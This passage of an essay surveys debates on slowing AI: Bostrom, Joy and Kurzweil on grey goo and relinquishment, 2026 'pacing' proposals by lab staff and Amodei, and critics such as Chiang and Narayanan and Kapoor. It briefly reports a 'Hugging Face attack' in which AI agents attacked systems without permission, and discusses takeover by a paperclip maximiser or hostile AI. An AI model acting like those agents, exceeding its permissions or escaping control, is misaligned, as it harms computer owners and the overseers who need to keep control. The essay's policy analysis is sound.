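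Bostrom lists many ways a halt could backfire. Countries might cheat in secret, or exempt their armed forces and so push AI towards destructive uses. Chips and methods might keep improving during the halt, so that AI would leap ahead when it ended. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would prevent that leap by also covering chips and research. But it would need closer surveillance, which would increase another risk Bostrom raises, that the system of control might become totalitarian.

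### Joy, Kurzweil and grey goo

Kurzweil had a similar argument about other technologies with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy dates his unease to the day he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He came to fear that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would endanger humanity because their products, unlike nuclear bombs, could copy themselves.

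One of his examples was "grey goo", a name the engineer Eric Drexler gave in 1986 to tiny machines that eat living things to make more of themselves. Grey goo would transform the Earth much as a paperclip maximiser would, but without any intelligence. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil calculated that such machines would need about 130 doublings to consume all life. At one doubling every 100 seconds, this would take about three and a half hours, though he expected them to take weeks to spread. If somebody malicious first scattered them thinly around the world and then set them all multiplying at once, they would need only about 50 more doublings, which would take less than an hour and a half.

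Joy recommended "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous. He took some hope from the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons. Kurzweil replied in *Promise + Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called giving up technological progress "economic suicide". He argued in a 2003 article, quoted in Boing Boing's *Kurzweil and Joy on the 21st century* (2003), that people had no choice but to prepare defences, because these technologies were advancing on hundreds of fronts.

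Kurzweil accepted a narrower form of relinquishment. He thought engineers should never build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Other self-copying machines could fetch their instructions from a central computer each time they made a copy, so that any that escaped could not multiply. He also wanted a nanotechnological immune system in place before an attack, because nobody could build one in an hour and a half once an attack began. Joy had already objected that such a shield might attack living things, as the human immune system sometimes attacks the body.

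The history of biological weapons gives some support to each scenario's recommendations. Most countries have given up these weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme. Advanced AI should be easier to police than biological weapons, because training it takes scarce chips and huge amounts of electricity. That advantage could disappear if better methods reduce the number of chips needed.

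Kurzweil's defences also work better against grey goo than against a paperclip maximiser, because goo can't study the immune system and look for a weakness. Kurzweil admitted in 2005 that no purely technical defence would reliably stop a hostile AI, because the more intelligent side would find a way round it. Even so, he declined to support a proposed pause in 2023, partly because anyone who paused could fall behind those who didn't.

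### Slowing down without stopping

By July 2026, many of the people building AI wanted at least the ability to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked the American government to help develop the tools to do so. The statement concerns "automated AI development", in which AI does the research (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported the statement in similarly cautious terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

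The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies find it hard to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. The Hugging Face attack frightened Altman enough to pause his own company's training. He then said that AI companies might have to pace development while society "hardens" itself against the new capabilities.

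Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up AI research and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

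1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In Bostrom's terms, he believes that the rate at which research reduces risk used to be close to zero and is now high. If he is right, an extra year or two is worth far more now than it was then, although the same reasoning could justify postponing any slowdown until the models are better still.

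Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk also supported Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in a company's own tests.

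Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. The newspaper had some reason to, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop it from overtaking the United States. This makes his third step harder, because China would have to accept a slower race in which it stayed behind.

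Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A voluntary White House accord recommends similar steps to other companies, and the American government has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei now wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

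In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He also criticises Amodei's strategy of leading the industry so that competitors copy the leader's safety practices, because they copy the race to superintelligence too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can have some influence without leading. His case for leading therefore depends on the extra influence being worth the extra speed, and he offers little evidence of that beyond his experience of recruitment.

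### Are they useful guides at all?

Some critics think both scenarios distract from what is happening now. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed a scenario similar to the paperclip maximiser, in which a strawberry-picking AI destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. He argued that technology executives find this story convincing because the AI resembles their own companies, which pursue growth and ignore the damage. He thought that corporations, like the AI, lack insight, the ability to step back and question their own goals. On this view, regulating companies is a more urgent concern than imaginary machines.

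The danger could be real even if Chiang is right about why the story appeals to executives. A corporation depends on employees who can refuse orders, customers who can leave and courts that can fine it, whereas a paperclip maximiser with a decisive strategic advantage would need none of them. If companies already behave somewhat like maximisers, that is a reason to worry more about letting them build powerful AI in a hurry, and the laws Amodei proposes would apply to companies.

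Other critics compare the scenarios with religious beliefs about the end of the world. The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci pointed out in 2010 that enthusiasts for mind uploading, like apocalyptic Jews and Christians in antiquity, expect a new world to arrive soon and to live in it forever in better bodies. The paperclip maximiser could easily be the equivalent of damnation. The comparison is easy to apply to Kurzweil, who takes large numbers of supplements in the hope of living until the technology arrives.

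People can reach a religious-sounding conclusion for good reasons. Nuclear war resembles Armageddon, for example, but that doesn't refute the physics behind it. Comparing the two AI scenarios to religion is more useful as a warning about wishful thinking, and part of that warning can be tested. If forecasters were mainly hoping to be saved, they should tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before they expect to die. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found little sign of this. However, over a third of the forecasters put the date 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to excite people long before most of them can check the prediction.

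The most practical criticism comes from "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the paperclip scenario assumes that people would give great power to a machine that had never proved itself in less important work. In practice, a business would notice a system's absurd interpretations of instructions long before putting the system in charge of a steel industry.

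They therefore recommend making society more resilient to failures and attacks, whatever their source, through measures such as stronger computer security and better incident reporting. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, because a single failure or abuse there could do more harm. Much of this advice would be useful even if they are wrong about superintelligence.

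Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model on the day they finish training it and have already handed much of their coding to AI. The Hugging Face attack also counts against the idea that machines will have to earn power gradually, because nobody gave those agents permission to attack anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better security would have contained the agents and that companies will learn from the failure, as airlines learned from crashes. But airlines could learn because no single crash killed everyone, and a company that loses control of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt.
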